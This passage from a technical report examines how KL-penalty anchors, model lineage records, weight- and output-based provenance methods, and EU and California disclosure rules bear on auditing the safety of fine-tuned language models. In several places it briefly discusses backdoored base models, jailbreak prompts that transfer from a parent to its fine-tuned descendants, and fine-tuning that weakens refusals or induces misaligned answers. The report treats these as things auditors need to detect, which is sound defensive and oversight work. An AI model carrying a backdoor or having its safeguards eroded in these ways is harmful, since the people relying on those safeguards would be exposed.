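Han and Takahashi list each model's training method and data, but not whether its maker used a KL penalty or what value of β they chose. Two of the small Qwen models had been through reinforcement learning, where such a penalty is common. One had almost the same safety score as the official instruct model and the other scored 18.5 points higher, but both accepted far fewer harmless requests. These changes could have happened with a weak KL penalty or with none.

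Evidence from DPO is slightly more informative because the DPO loss always includes an implicit anchor. In both main branches of Olmo 3, the unsafe rate on AILuminate rose by more than four points during the DPO stage. The anchor evidently did not prevent a decline in safety, but it may still have had an effect, since the decline might have been greater with a smaller β.

Taraghi and colleagues found that changes in safety varied less under DPO than under SFT, with standard deviations of 3.5 and 9.9 points. We would expect this if the anchor restrained the policy, but the two methods also learn from different kinds of examples. Gemma, the only model with a significant average decline, also had no DPO runs because of a technical incompatibility. Taraghi and colleagues did not compare values of β, which would have been a better test of the anchor's role.

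Fine-tuning through a company's online service can hide even more of the process. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on the same ordinary data, it became less willing to fulfil harmful requests, unlike the open models. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards during training or when the model was answering, but they could not separate the effects of any safeguards from those of the fine-tuning.

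An auditor with the weights of a released model and its parent could measure the KL divergence between them on harmful requests without knowing the training recipe. A small value would show that the model had stayed close to its parent on those requests, but a low learning rate, a short run or training on the model's own outputs could have the same effect as a KL penalty. The measurement also depends on having the right parent. An auditor who compared Aegis-SFT-DPO with Meta's instruct model, for example, would be using a checkpoint that was probably never its anchor.

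## How is model lineage recorded, and can a missing lineage be recovered?

An auditor must know a model's parent to measure how far the model has moved from it. For most open models, the only record is whatever the uploader wrote on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. If that record is missing or wrong, the auditor may still be able to infer the parent from the model itself.

### Who writes the record

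Someone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can add a tag that names the parent model and the kind of change: fine-tuning, an adapter (a small set of added weights, as in LoRA), a merge, or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision). Together, these tags form a model tree. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. In their data, the tree for one of IBM's Granite models had 147 members across five generations.

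The lineage tag is optional and self-reported. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, point out that no mechanism exists to verify it. They add that an uploader can introduce errors without bad intent, by forgetting an entry or re-uploading someone else's model.

Even a correct tag may not identify the anchor. A developer might start from a Llama model, run SFT and then DPO, and upload only the final model. The tag would point to Llama, although the anchor for DPO was probably an SFT checkpoint that nobody published. The tag also doesn't record β or the reward.

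Those details would have to go in the model card, which the uploader also writes, often with help from software. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of derived models had cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". When training software copies the parent's name from its own settings, the name is probably more reliable than one typed by hand, but the software has no information about how the parent was made.

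Large laboratories publish longer documents, usually called system cards, with their main models. These report far more testing than an ordinary model card, but the laboratory still decides what to disclose about training. Outside testers who contribute results usually examine the finished model rather than its training history.

A fully open release helps outsiders check how a model was trained. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI published the data sources and intermediate checkpoints, which let Latif and colleagues measure safety after each training stage. Someone with enough computing power could also repeat parts of the training.

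### How much uploaders disclose

According to Laufer and colleagues, 67% of the models had a model card, and the median card was 238 words long. Nearly all models with a recorded parent or child had a card, but on average the parent's card was roughly twice as long as the child's. In 15% of about 320,000 parent–child links, the child had a different licence from its parent, usually with looser terms that sometimes appeared to conflict with the parent's licence.

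Han and Takahashi examined the contents of model cards more closely to choose models for their safety audit. In a January 2026 census, they found 2,688 fine-tuned models and adapters derived from four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They kept the 1,298 whose cards contained keywords about fine-tuning or safety, then used a language model to check whether each card explicitly documented the task, the training method, the dataset and anything related to safety. They repeated the process for two larger base models.

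| Base models | Models found | Cards kept | Task | Method | Dataset | Safety | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four with 1–2B parameters | 2,688 | 1,298 | 82% | 82% | 28% | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 81% | 90% | 35% | 14% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 114 | 89% | 92% | 50% | 11% | 4% |

The percentages are shares of the cards kept, so they overstate how well people document fine-tuned models in general. Only 13% of all 2,688 small models had a card that passed the filter and named a dataset, though some of the discarded cards may have named one too. The safety column can also mislead, because in the final selection Han and Takahashi counted a card as having a safety note if it documented the *removal* of refusals. A card could pass the question on method by mentioning SFT or DPO, without giving β or naming the anchor.

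The census can't measure how often uploaders leave out the parent, because Han and Takahashi found the models by searching for tags that name one. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) paid annotators to record the derivations, training methods and data sources of 2,875 heavily downloaded models by hand, because Hugging Face's metadata often lacked them.

They also found that models with disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025. Part of this fall may be due to a change in what people download. In 2022, most downloads were of small models for classifying or indexing text, such as Google's BERT, but large generative models are now much more popular. The 2025 figure is therefore more relevant to someone choosing an anchor for a chatbot.

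### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without naming its parent model. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026) describes how a developer soon found a model identifier beginning with "kimi-k2p5-rl", evidence that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The identifier contained the parent's name and the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning.

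Moonshot responded by congratulating Cursor and called the arrangement "an authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March. Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training.

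Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later named Kimi K2.5 and described how Cursor had trained it further. Cursor first continued pretraining on a large dataset, mostly of code, extended the model's context length, and ran a short phase of SFT on coding tasks. It then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, with a KL term for regularization.

Cursor explains its choice of KL estimator in unusual detail. It uses −ln q, where q is again the anchor's probability divided by the policy's, because the variance of the popular k3 estimator grows very large when the two distributions are far apart. But *EMA Policy Gradient* showed that differentiating −ln q directly does not, on average, move the policy towards the anchor. Subtracting the estimated divergence from the reward does. The passage that introduces the KL term doesn't specify which method Cursor used, the value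 of β, or which checkpoint served as the anchor.

The KL penalty's effect would depend heavily on which model was the anchor. If it was the checkpoint where reinforcement learning began, as is common, the penalty restrained only that last stage. Continued pretraining and SFT could already have weakened Kimi's refusals, and the penalty would then have helped keep them weak. If the anchor was the original Kimi K2.5, the penalty would have pulled the model back towards its earlier behaviour.

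Rewards can change during training. Cursor rewarded good coding style and communication as well as correct solutions, and penalized habits such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. It sometimes added rewards partway through when it noticed new behaviour, such as the model writing long chains of reasoning in code comments. A list of the final rewards would therefore not fully describe the training.

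Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 before all this, and Cursor can know only what Moonshot published or shared privately about that training. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also builds on Kimi K2.5, so the same limit applies to it.

### Inferring kinship from weights

Composer 2's parent was identified from a revealing name. A developer who has the weights of both a suspect model and its possible parents can compare them directly, which is more reliable.

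Subtracting one set of weights from the other works only if the two models have the same shape and arrangement. Reordering the neurons in a layer, for example, moves the numbers in its weight matrices without changing any output, so subtraction could make a reordered copy look unrelated. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing what each layer does to tokens.

The method first absorbs scaling constants into neighbouring matrices, since the same overall scale can be split between them in many equivalent ways. It then finds the tokens that all the models share. For each layer, it computes tables with a row and a column for every shared token. One table describes how tokens attend to each other, and another describes what a token contributes to the output when another token attends to it. Reordering neurons or rotating the model's internal coordinates does not change these tables.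 Because the tables are very large, the method compresses each into a sketch of 16,384 numbers and joins the sketches into a fingerprint for the layer.

Each model now has a set of fingerprints, which span a subspace of a much larger space. If P_A and P_B are the projections onto the two models' subspaces, and r_A and r_B are the dimensions of those subspaces, the distance D between the models is given by

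cos D = ⟨P_A, P_B⟩ / √( r_A · r_B )

where ⟨P_A, P_B⟩ measures how much the subspaces overlap. D is zero for a copy and close to π/2, or 1.571, for unrelated models. Suppose someone deletes 4 of a model's 28 layers. The overlap is then 24, so cos D = 24/√(28 · 24) ≈ 0.926 and D ≈ 0.388. Ritch measured exactly this value after deleting four layers from a small Qwen model.

Ritch tested the method on a published benchmark of 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. Its AUROC was 0.991, meaning a randomly chosen related pair had a smaller distance than a randomly chosen unrelated pair 99.1% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated pairs as related, it found 96.7% of the related ones. The benchmark creators' own method had achieved a perfect score, but it requires the models to share a tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens.

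Ritch proves that D ignores the rearrangements described above. But Spanner produces a distance, not a statistical test with a chosen error rate, so a user still has to decide how small a distance counts as evidence of descent.

One of the two related pairs that Spanner missed was probably mislabelled in the benchmark. The benchmark listed an Nvidia reasoning model as a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's card lists a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as its base.

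Ritch also used Spanner to check 101 parent labels on Hugging Face and found two models that appeared unrelated to their listed parents. Several others were related to the listed parent but much closer to another model. For example, eight models listed Qwen3-1.7B, the post-trained version, as their parent, but their weights were almost identical to those of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Another model's name and tag indicated the base version, but its weights matched a trimmed copy of the post-trained one.

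These cases resemble the apparent mix-up over Aegis-SFT-DPO, but Ritch does not call the labels definitely wrong. The models weren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate an error rate for the whole site. Such an estimate would be affordable, since comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters with each other would cost about $30 in computing time, not counting downloads.

### Inferring kinship from outputs

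If the weights are unavailable, an auditor can compare what the models write. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, propose a test that takes a target model and a pool of candidates and returns a set of likely ancestors. One version works as follows:

1. Give the target and every candidate the same 100,000 unfinished sentences, and have each model predict the next token.
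2. For each sentence, record how far each candidate's prediction is from the target's, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Average these distances for each candidate, subtract the average for the whole pool, and divide by a measure of variability. The candidate with the lowest result is the most suspicious.
4. Shuffle the distances among the candidates at random within each sentence, and find the lowest result again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
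5. If at most 5% of the shuffles give a result as low as the real one, move the most suspicious candidate into the ancestor set and return to step 3 with the others. Otherwise stop.

Testing the pool as a whole avoids the buildup of false matches that comes from testing each candidate separately. If each test has a 1% chance of wrongly naming an unrelated model, 50 independent tests have a 39% chance of naming at least one. In experiments with no true parent among the candidates, methods that tested each candidate separately became much less accurate as the pool grew.

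Qiu and colleagues assembled 455 models from Hugging Face, each with at most 3 billion parameters. When they hid two true ancestors among 50 candidates, their procedure found both 96% of the time and identified 2.1 models as ancestors on average. They took the correct answers from links declared on Hugging Face, so this accuracy partly depends on the records the method is meant to check.

The theorem guarantees that, as the number of sentences grows, the chance of including every true ancestor that is in the pool is at least 95%. It doesn't cover a real parent that is missing from the pool, for example because its developer never released it. Coverage fell below 95% in some experiments with too few sentences.

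The guarantee against wrongly including unrelated models is weaker. The procedure stops when it can no longer tell the remaining candidates apart, but unrelated models can also differ in how much they resemble the target, perhaps because some were trained on similar text. With enough sentences, the test should detect these differences and start adding unrelated models. Qiu and colleagues prove that the set will be exactly right if every ancestor is clearly closer to the target than every unrelated model is, but the procedure also seems to need the unrelated models to be about equally distant from the target. In practice the sets stayed small, so this may not be a serious problem at the scale they tested.

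### Retraining, merging and distillation

Ritch compared Spanner with PhyloLM, an older method that measures the distance between models' outputs. The table gives the median distances for different kinds of relationship. The two methods use different scales, so distances can be compared only within a column.

| Relationship | Distance between weights | Distance between outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model and its parent | 0.14 | 0.25 |
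| Merged model and its parents | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Before and after continued pretraining | 1.44 | 0.43 |
| Before and after pruning, then distillation | 1.57 | 0.44 |
| Distilled student and its teacher | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| Unrelated models from the same laboratory | 1.57 | 0.78 |
| Unrelated models from different laboratories | 1.57 | 1.16 |

Either method easily detects ordinary fine-tuning and merging, but heavy retraining can almost erase the evidence in the weights. In one test, two training runs started from the same initial weights and used nearly the same data. They were 0.38 apart after 512 steps, 1.46 after 4,000 and 1.55 at the end, when they looked almost unrelated. A company that continues pretraining on Cursor's scale might therefore produce a model whose weights hold little evidence of its parent. Outputs could still help, since models wrote fairly similar text before and after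 continued pretraining.

Pruning, which removes parts of a network, is harder to trace when distillation follows it. Meta made Llama-3.2-1B from Llama-3.1-8B by pruning and then distillation. Of the 83 documented parent–child pairs in Ritch's main comparison between laboratories, Spanner missed only this one.

Distillation alone leaves no trace that Spanner can detect, because the student learns from the teacher's text and receives none of its weights. Comparing outputs doesn't reliably reveal it. The median student was further from its teacher than two unrelated models from the same laboratory were from each other, though Ritch had only seven teacher-student pairs and the results varied widely. This gap is serious because a teacher's traits can easily pass to its student.

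Ritch did not test Spanner on models whose origins someone had tried to hide. A developer who publishes a false lineage might also disguise the weights.

### Which model is the parent?

The distance between two models is the same in both directions, so it can show that they are related but not which came first. An auditor needs that order to work out which model could have been the other's anchor.

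*Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a third model from the same family, called a witness. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same parent on different tasks. The weight changes from the parent to each child usually point in almost unrelated directions. But the changes from one child to the parent and to the other child share a component, because both include undoing the first child's training.

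The geometry is simple. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between the two children's changes, and let λ be the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the witness's. Seen from the parent, the cosine between the directions to the other two models is ρ. Seen from the first child it is

(λ − ρ) / √( λ² + 1 − 2λρ )

If the changes are equal in size and at right angles, the cosine is 0 from the parent and 0.71 from the child. The rule is to choose the model with the lower cosine as the parent, which works whenever ρ is less than λ/2. It can fail if the child changed much less than the witness did. For example, with λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the cosine is 0.1 from the parent and 0 from the child, so the rule mistakes the child for the parent.

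On 176 language models from 16 families, the method chose the right parent 95.3% of the time with one witness and 99.4% when the researchers averaged over all available witnesses. An earlier method, which picks the model with the smaller weights as the parent, was right 77% of the time. Li and colleagues found it harder to tell parent-child pairs from siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82%.

All of this assumes the auditor already knows the models belong to one family and that their weight matrices line up. The correct answers again came from Hugging Face's metadata, and most pairs were a base model and a direct descendant. For merges of two models with a common parent, the method usually placed the merged model after that parent, but it can't identify which models went into the merge.

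### Rebuilding a family tree

Ogawa and colleagues try to recover a whole lineage tree, including the direction of each link, without access to the weights, using only the probability that each model gives to chosen text. Their method uses the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and that models descended from the fine-tuned one inherit some of this increase.

For two models f and m, and examples of a task t, let δ(t) be the average log-probability per token under m minus the average under f. If f is m's parent and m had one further round of training, δ should be clearly positive for one task and near zero for the others. The method therefore gives each possible link from f to m the score

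largest δ − max( second-largest δ, |smallest δ| )

Suppose someone trains a base model on mathematics, then trains the result on translation. Compared with the mathematics model, the final model might have a δ of 0.5 for translation and about zero for mathematics, which gives a score of 0.5. Compared with the base model, it might have a δ of 0.5 for translation and 0.6 for mathematics, which gives a score of only 0.1. After scoring every pair, an algorithm finds the tree with the highest total score.

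The researchers built 25 trees of seven or nine models. Their main method found the right parent for 74% of the models when it used the actual training examples, and for 56% when it used other examples of the same tasks. A simple comparison of outputs, given the root of the tree, found the right parent for 62% and 51%, respectively.

Even these results required Ogawa and colleagues to assume that the auditor knows the original base model and every task used in the tree, that no intermediate model is missing, and that each step is fine-tuning on a single task, with no merging. An auditor with an undocumented anchor may know none of this. The method also works best with the original training examples, which developers often don't disclose.

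Recovering lineage is much easier with access to the weights. In the same 25 trees, joining models by the distance between their weights recovered every link, but not which model was the parent. Ritch tried the harder task of grouping released models into families, each made up of a model and all its documented descendants. Spanner recovered 35 to 40 of 49 families, depending on the tree-building algorithm, while PhyloLM recovered 19 or 20.

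### From kinship to training history

An auditor who knows a model's parent can read the parent's documentation, measure the KL divergence between the two models, and use methods such as STIFLE that require the starting model. Knowing the parent may also help the auditor identify likely attacks. Ogawa and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2025), who found that adversarial prompts developed on a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models did. The audits of released models lacked this kind of evidence of inherited weaknesses.

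Ancestry also helps predict a model's abilities. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,934 Hugging Face models and found that including family relationships raised the correlation between predicted and actual benchmark scores by up to 7 to 10 percentage points. The benchmarks covered reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, so the result doesn't show how well ancestry predicts refusals.

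But models with the same parent can be trained very differently. A lineage test should identify Sabbaghi and colleagues' FRPO and GRPO versions of Mistral as children of the same model, but it would not show which had the more durable safeguards.

An auditor with the probabilities of both parent and child can learn somewhat more. Suppose the child went through two rounds of KL-regularized training, each anchored to the preceding checkpoint, and each reached its optimum. The closed-form solution then gives, for any response y to a prompt,

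ln( child(y) / parent(y) ) = r₁(y)/β₁ + r₂(y)/β₂ + constant

The left side is measurable, and comparing two responses removes the constant. If the parent refuses a request 20% of the time and the child 80%, the odds of refusal have risen by a factor of 16, so the reward terms on the right must be higher for refusing than for complying by ln 16, or about 2.8. With a single round of training, that could mean a reward gap of 0.28 at β = 0.1 or 1.4 at β = 0.5. With two rounds, we can't tell from the total how much each contributed, or whether one encouraged refusal while the other discouraged it. Real training also stops short of the optimum, so even the total is only a rough guide to the earlier rewards.

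The distance between weights, D, is an even less direct guide. When Ritch added random noise to a small Qwen model, D² was almost exactly proportional to the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary text. But training doesn't change weights at random, and equally large changes can affect refusals very differently. Ritch leaves open how large D can become before a parent's safeguards stop working.

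Lineage methods can sometimes provide evidence about training data. Ogawa and colleagues predicted whether a model's training had included a task by checking whether the model gave the task's training examples a higher probability than the base model did. The predictions were correct in 86% of cases. An auditor who suspected that an anchor had been trained on a particular publicly available safety dataset could try the same comparison. The researchers tested only SFT, so the approach might not work for preference training or reinforcement learning. The auditor also needs a specific dataset to test, and won't have one if the developer kept its safety data private.

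## What would disclosure rules and proposals reveal about an anchor?

Tests on weights and outputs can point to a model's likely parent, but they can't recover a private safety dataset or the β in a developer's settings file. Only disclosure can supply those. Someone about to fine-tune a model needs five facts about it:

- the exact parent checkpoint, because a base model and its instruct version can differ greatly in safety;
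- the order of the training stages, because a later stage can undo part of an earlier one;
- the data and rewards used for safety, which indicate what kinds of harmful request the safeguards cover;
- the anchor and β at each stage, which show what earlier developers held the model close to, and how tightly;
- known failures, which a new KL penalty may otherwise preserve.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

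The EU AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market, to document it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, so many popular anchors qualify.

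The EU AI Act requires providers to prepare two sets of documents, and the fuller set is for the authorities. Under *Annex XI*, that set must cover "training methodologies and techniques", the main design choices and the reasons for them, the objective that the developer trained the model to pursue and, where applicable, "the relevance of the different parameters". An official could reasonably read that last phrase as including β, but a provider could answer it without mentioning a KL penalty.

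The second set is for downstream providers, meaning companies that build the model into their own AI systems. Its minimum contents, listed on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, include the model's intended tasks, architecture and licence, and the "type and provenance" of its training data. The list doesn't mention a parent model or any training method. A developer who only fine-tunes the model and publishes new weights may not count as a downstream provider, because the Act defines that group by the AI systems they build.

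A voluntary Code of Practice gives providers a standard way to meet these duties. Its *Model Documentation Form* marks who may see each answer. Downstream providers should receive their part without asking. The authorities must request theirs, and may request only what they strictly need.

The form's "Model dependencies" entry is an important improvement on Annex XII. A provider that has modified or fine-tuned another general-purpose model must name that model and the relevant version, and downstream providers can see the answer. But the entry covers only models "previously placed on the market", so a company would not have to list an SFT checkpoint that it trained itself, used as the anchor for DPO and never released.

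Only the authorities can see the order of training. On the form, providers describe "the main steps or stages involved in the training process", with a recommended length of 400 words. The sample answer describes a model trained to predict the next word and then trained for ten passes over a dataset of human preferences. It doesn't mention an anchor, β, or which harmful requests the preferences covered, so a provider who followed it closely would leave out most of what a fine-tuner needs.

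Downstream providers also learn little about distillation. They see ticked boxes for the sources of the training data, including one for unpublished synthetic data that the model's provider generated. Only the authorities see which models generated that data. A provider who trained on a public collection such as the Tülu 3 examples could tick the box for publicly available datasets, and downstream providers would not learn from that answer that GPT-4o wrote some of the examples.

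The rules treat known failures unevenly. The Act's main text requires the documents for authorities to include the model's evaluation results, but Annex XI details this requirement only for models with "systemic risk", and the form has no field for evaluation results. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the documents for downstream providers should help them understand a model's "capabilities and limitations". A provider could therefore complete every field of the form and still not meet that aim.

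### Extra reports for the most powerful models

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate others. For these models, Annex XI also requires a description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning", where applicable. This requirement comes closest to covering safety training directly.

The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), asks signatories to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. The report describes the training method and data, how these differ from those of the company's other models, the topics on which the model should refuse, and the safety measures and their limitations. It includes all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

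Evaluators must also test whether safeguards withstand "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking" when this matters to the risk decision. The results could help a fine-tuner considerably, because anchors with similar safety scores can lose safety at different rates. But the full report goes to the AI Office. Signatories publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove material that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

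Under the same chapter, a company can skip some tests on a new model by showing that it is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", one whose risks the company already knows to be acceptable. This reference model is not an anchor in the training sense. To use another company's model as the reference, the company needs "sufficient visibility" into that model's capabilities, tendencies and safety measures, and must allow a wider safety margin for whatever it doesn't know.

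A fine-tuner could sensibly apply the same rule to an anchor, but the provision doesn't require a full training history. It also lets a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared serve as a reference without having undergone the full risk assessment, as long as the company has enough visibility into it and no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

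Most people who fine-tune a model take on none of these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

For the 7-billion-parameter model above, a modifier would have to train on about 5 trillion more tokens to meet the test. A run of a billion tokens, which is large for fine-tuning, is one five-thousandth of that. The guidelines say that few modifications currently meet the test and describe it as mainly forward-looking.

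Someone who starts from an undocumented anchor might become a provider sooner than someone whose anchor has a published token count, because a missing training record can lower the compute threshold. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original has systemic risk. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the lower threshold is roughly 800 billion tokens of training.

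Computing power is a poor measure of changes in safety. Kaczér and colleagues needed only 5,400 examples to make a Qwen model give misaligned answers to general questions. The European Commission could still treat such a change as significant, because the one-third test is only "indicative". But a developer who relied on the test would see no reason to report the change.

Small modifications can also add up without anyone becoming a provider. Suppose three teams in turn each use 30% of the original model's training compute. The final model has been trained with 1.9 times the original compute, but no team has crossed the threshold. A fourth team could receive a model very different from the documented one, with no legal record of the changes.

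Even a modifier who becomes a provider must document only the modification, including any new training data. This works well if the original developer has documented the rest. If that developer was exempt or left gaps, the modifier has no duty to supply the missing information.

How much disclosure rules reveal about an anchor depends on who may read the documents, as Cursor's Composer 2 shows. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's, or nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it would probably count as a provider. Under the form, it would then name the base model, Kimi K2.5, to companies that integrate Composer 2 and to authorities on request, but not to the public.

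### The exemption for open-source models

Fine-tuning with full control over the anchor requires its weights, so the rules for open models matter most. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from both sets of documents unless the model has systemic risk. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

To qualify for the exemption, the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission says the information on use should cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, capabilities and limitations. The information on limitations is the only part of these conditions that relates to any of the five facts, and a provider could describe limitations in general terms without listing known failures.

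The exemption rests partly on a recital to the Act, under which models count as highly transparent if their weights, architecture and usage information are public. This argument is weak with respect to lineage, because a backdoored model and a clean one can be equally open in this sense. Even according to the guidelines, an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, which is why the summary remains compulsory.

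Under the guidelines, a downloadable model is not exempt if its licence requires separate permission above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do, or if its use requires payment. A model under the Apache 2.0 licence would normally be exempt, so a developer may have a legal claim to more information about a restrictively licensed anchor than about a freely licensed one.

### What applies in December 2026

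The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

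Providers of models on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These models include Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the starting points for many of the experiments described earlier. Providers may omit information about training data that is unavailable or disproportionately hard to recover, but they must disclose and justify the gap. A fine-tuner could at least use that disclosure to decide what to test.

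The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 amending law, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. None of the main changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects the documentation of general-purpose models.

Downstream providers can now complain to the AI Office through a dedicated channel, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). This could help a company whose supplier has signed the Code but refuses to name a parent model. It would not help anyone obtain β, because no one has a clear duty to provide it.

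### California's two laws

California's AB 2013 requires more public disclosure than the EU does, but only about data. The AGORA database of AI laws has the current wording under *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The law covers free and paid systems released since 2022 and has no exemption for open-source models.

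The summary must describe the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data or labels, how the datasets serve the system's purpose, and whether the developer used synthetic data. It must also give "the dates the datasets were first used" during development, which could partly reveal the order of training. For example, if a preference dataset was first used in March and a set of worked reasoning examples in May, the developer probably ran preference training first. But the law doesn't require developers to disclose which training method they used each dataset for, or which model generated any synthetic data.

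Fine-tuning can trigger the disclosure duty again. Perkins Coie, a law firm, notes that a "substantial modification" includes an update based on retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works. That definition covers many more fine-tuners than the EU's one-third test. However, the law covers data "used by the developer", so a fine-tuner could plausibly describe only its own datasets and not the parent model's.

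The law is also vague. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" and contains no compliance mechanism. Another law firm, ECJ, explains that legislators chose this wording over a stricter requirement to describe each dataset. In its view, some developers may claim that the law requires only one collective summary of all their datasets, though this would arguably defeat the law's purpose. Such a summary could hide a small set of safety examples among trillions of tokens of web text.

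SB 53, California's law on frontier models, also took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Before releasing such a model, the developer must publish a report listing the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators.

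These summaries might reveal some serious failures. SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose a parent model, training stages, rewards or β, and its compute threshold is far above what it takes to train the small open models that most people fine-tune.

### Bills of materials and signatures

Technical standards are better suited to recording lineage. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components, so a company can quickly check whether any of the components it uses has a known flaw. Two of the main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models.

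SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile with fields for a model's limitations, safety risk, training information, and hyperparameters. It can also link a model to its training datasets and to the model it descends from. CycloneDX has a "pedigree" section that lists a component's ancestors, a model card with datasets and technical limitations, and a "formulation" section that can describe the steps used to make the component.

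SPDX and CycloneDX could each hold all five facts. For example, a developer could enter β as a hyperparameter in SPDX or as a custom property in CycloneDX. But neither format has a dedicated field for the anchor or β, and a file can be valid without either. A single entry of "β = 0.04" would also be ambiguous for a model that was trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning.

A bill of materials is most useful if every parent model also has one. Software could then follow the links back to the original base model and, if someone finds a backdoor in that base model, flag every descendant.

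Cryptographic signing addresses a different problem, which is whether files have changed since they were signed. The publisher computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the holder of the private key signed these exact files.

A signature doesn't show how the publisher trained the model. A publisher could sign a backdoored model, and the signature would prove only that the publisher released those files.

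Signing solves the problem of ambiguous names. If a safety audit gives the hash of the checkpoint it tested, a fine-tuner can confirm that the downloaded anchor is identical. A hash in a lineage record would also distinguish a base model from its instruct version, which several Hugging Face labels seem to mix up. The EU's form has a field for a secure hash, but the field is marked for the authorities, not for downstream providers.

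### The five facts compared

The table shows what each scheme requires or, for the technical formats, permits.

| Scheme | Who sees it | Parent checkpoint | Order of stages | Safety data and rewards | Anchor and β | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, downstream documents | Companies that integrate the model | Released parents only, under the voluntary form | No | General data sources; no rewards | No | General aim; no field |
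| EU, authorities' documents | Authorities, on request | Released parents, under the form | Yes, in outline | General description of data and training aims | Not named | Results listed in detail only for systemic risk |
| EU, Model Report | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | Not specifically | High-level description | Safety measures described | Not named | Yes, for systemic risks |
| EU, exempt open models | Public | No | No | Summary of training content; no rewards | No | General limitations |
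| California AB 2013 | Public | No | Dates of first use only | Dataset summary; no rewards | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Public | No | No | No | No | Summaries of catastrophic risk, large developers only |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Whoever receives the file | Optional | Optional | Optional | Possible, no dedicated field | Optional |
| Model signing | Anyone with the files | No | No | No | No | No |

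None of these schemes explicitly covers the anchor or β. Regulators designed the laws mainly around copyright, product integration and large-scale risks. A KL penalty matters little for those purposes, but it matters much more to the next person who trains the model.

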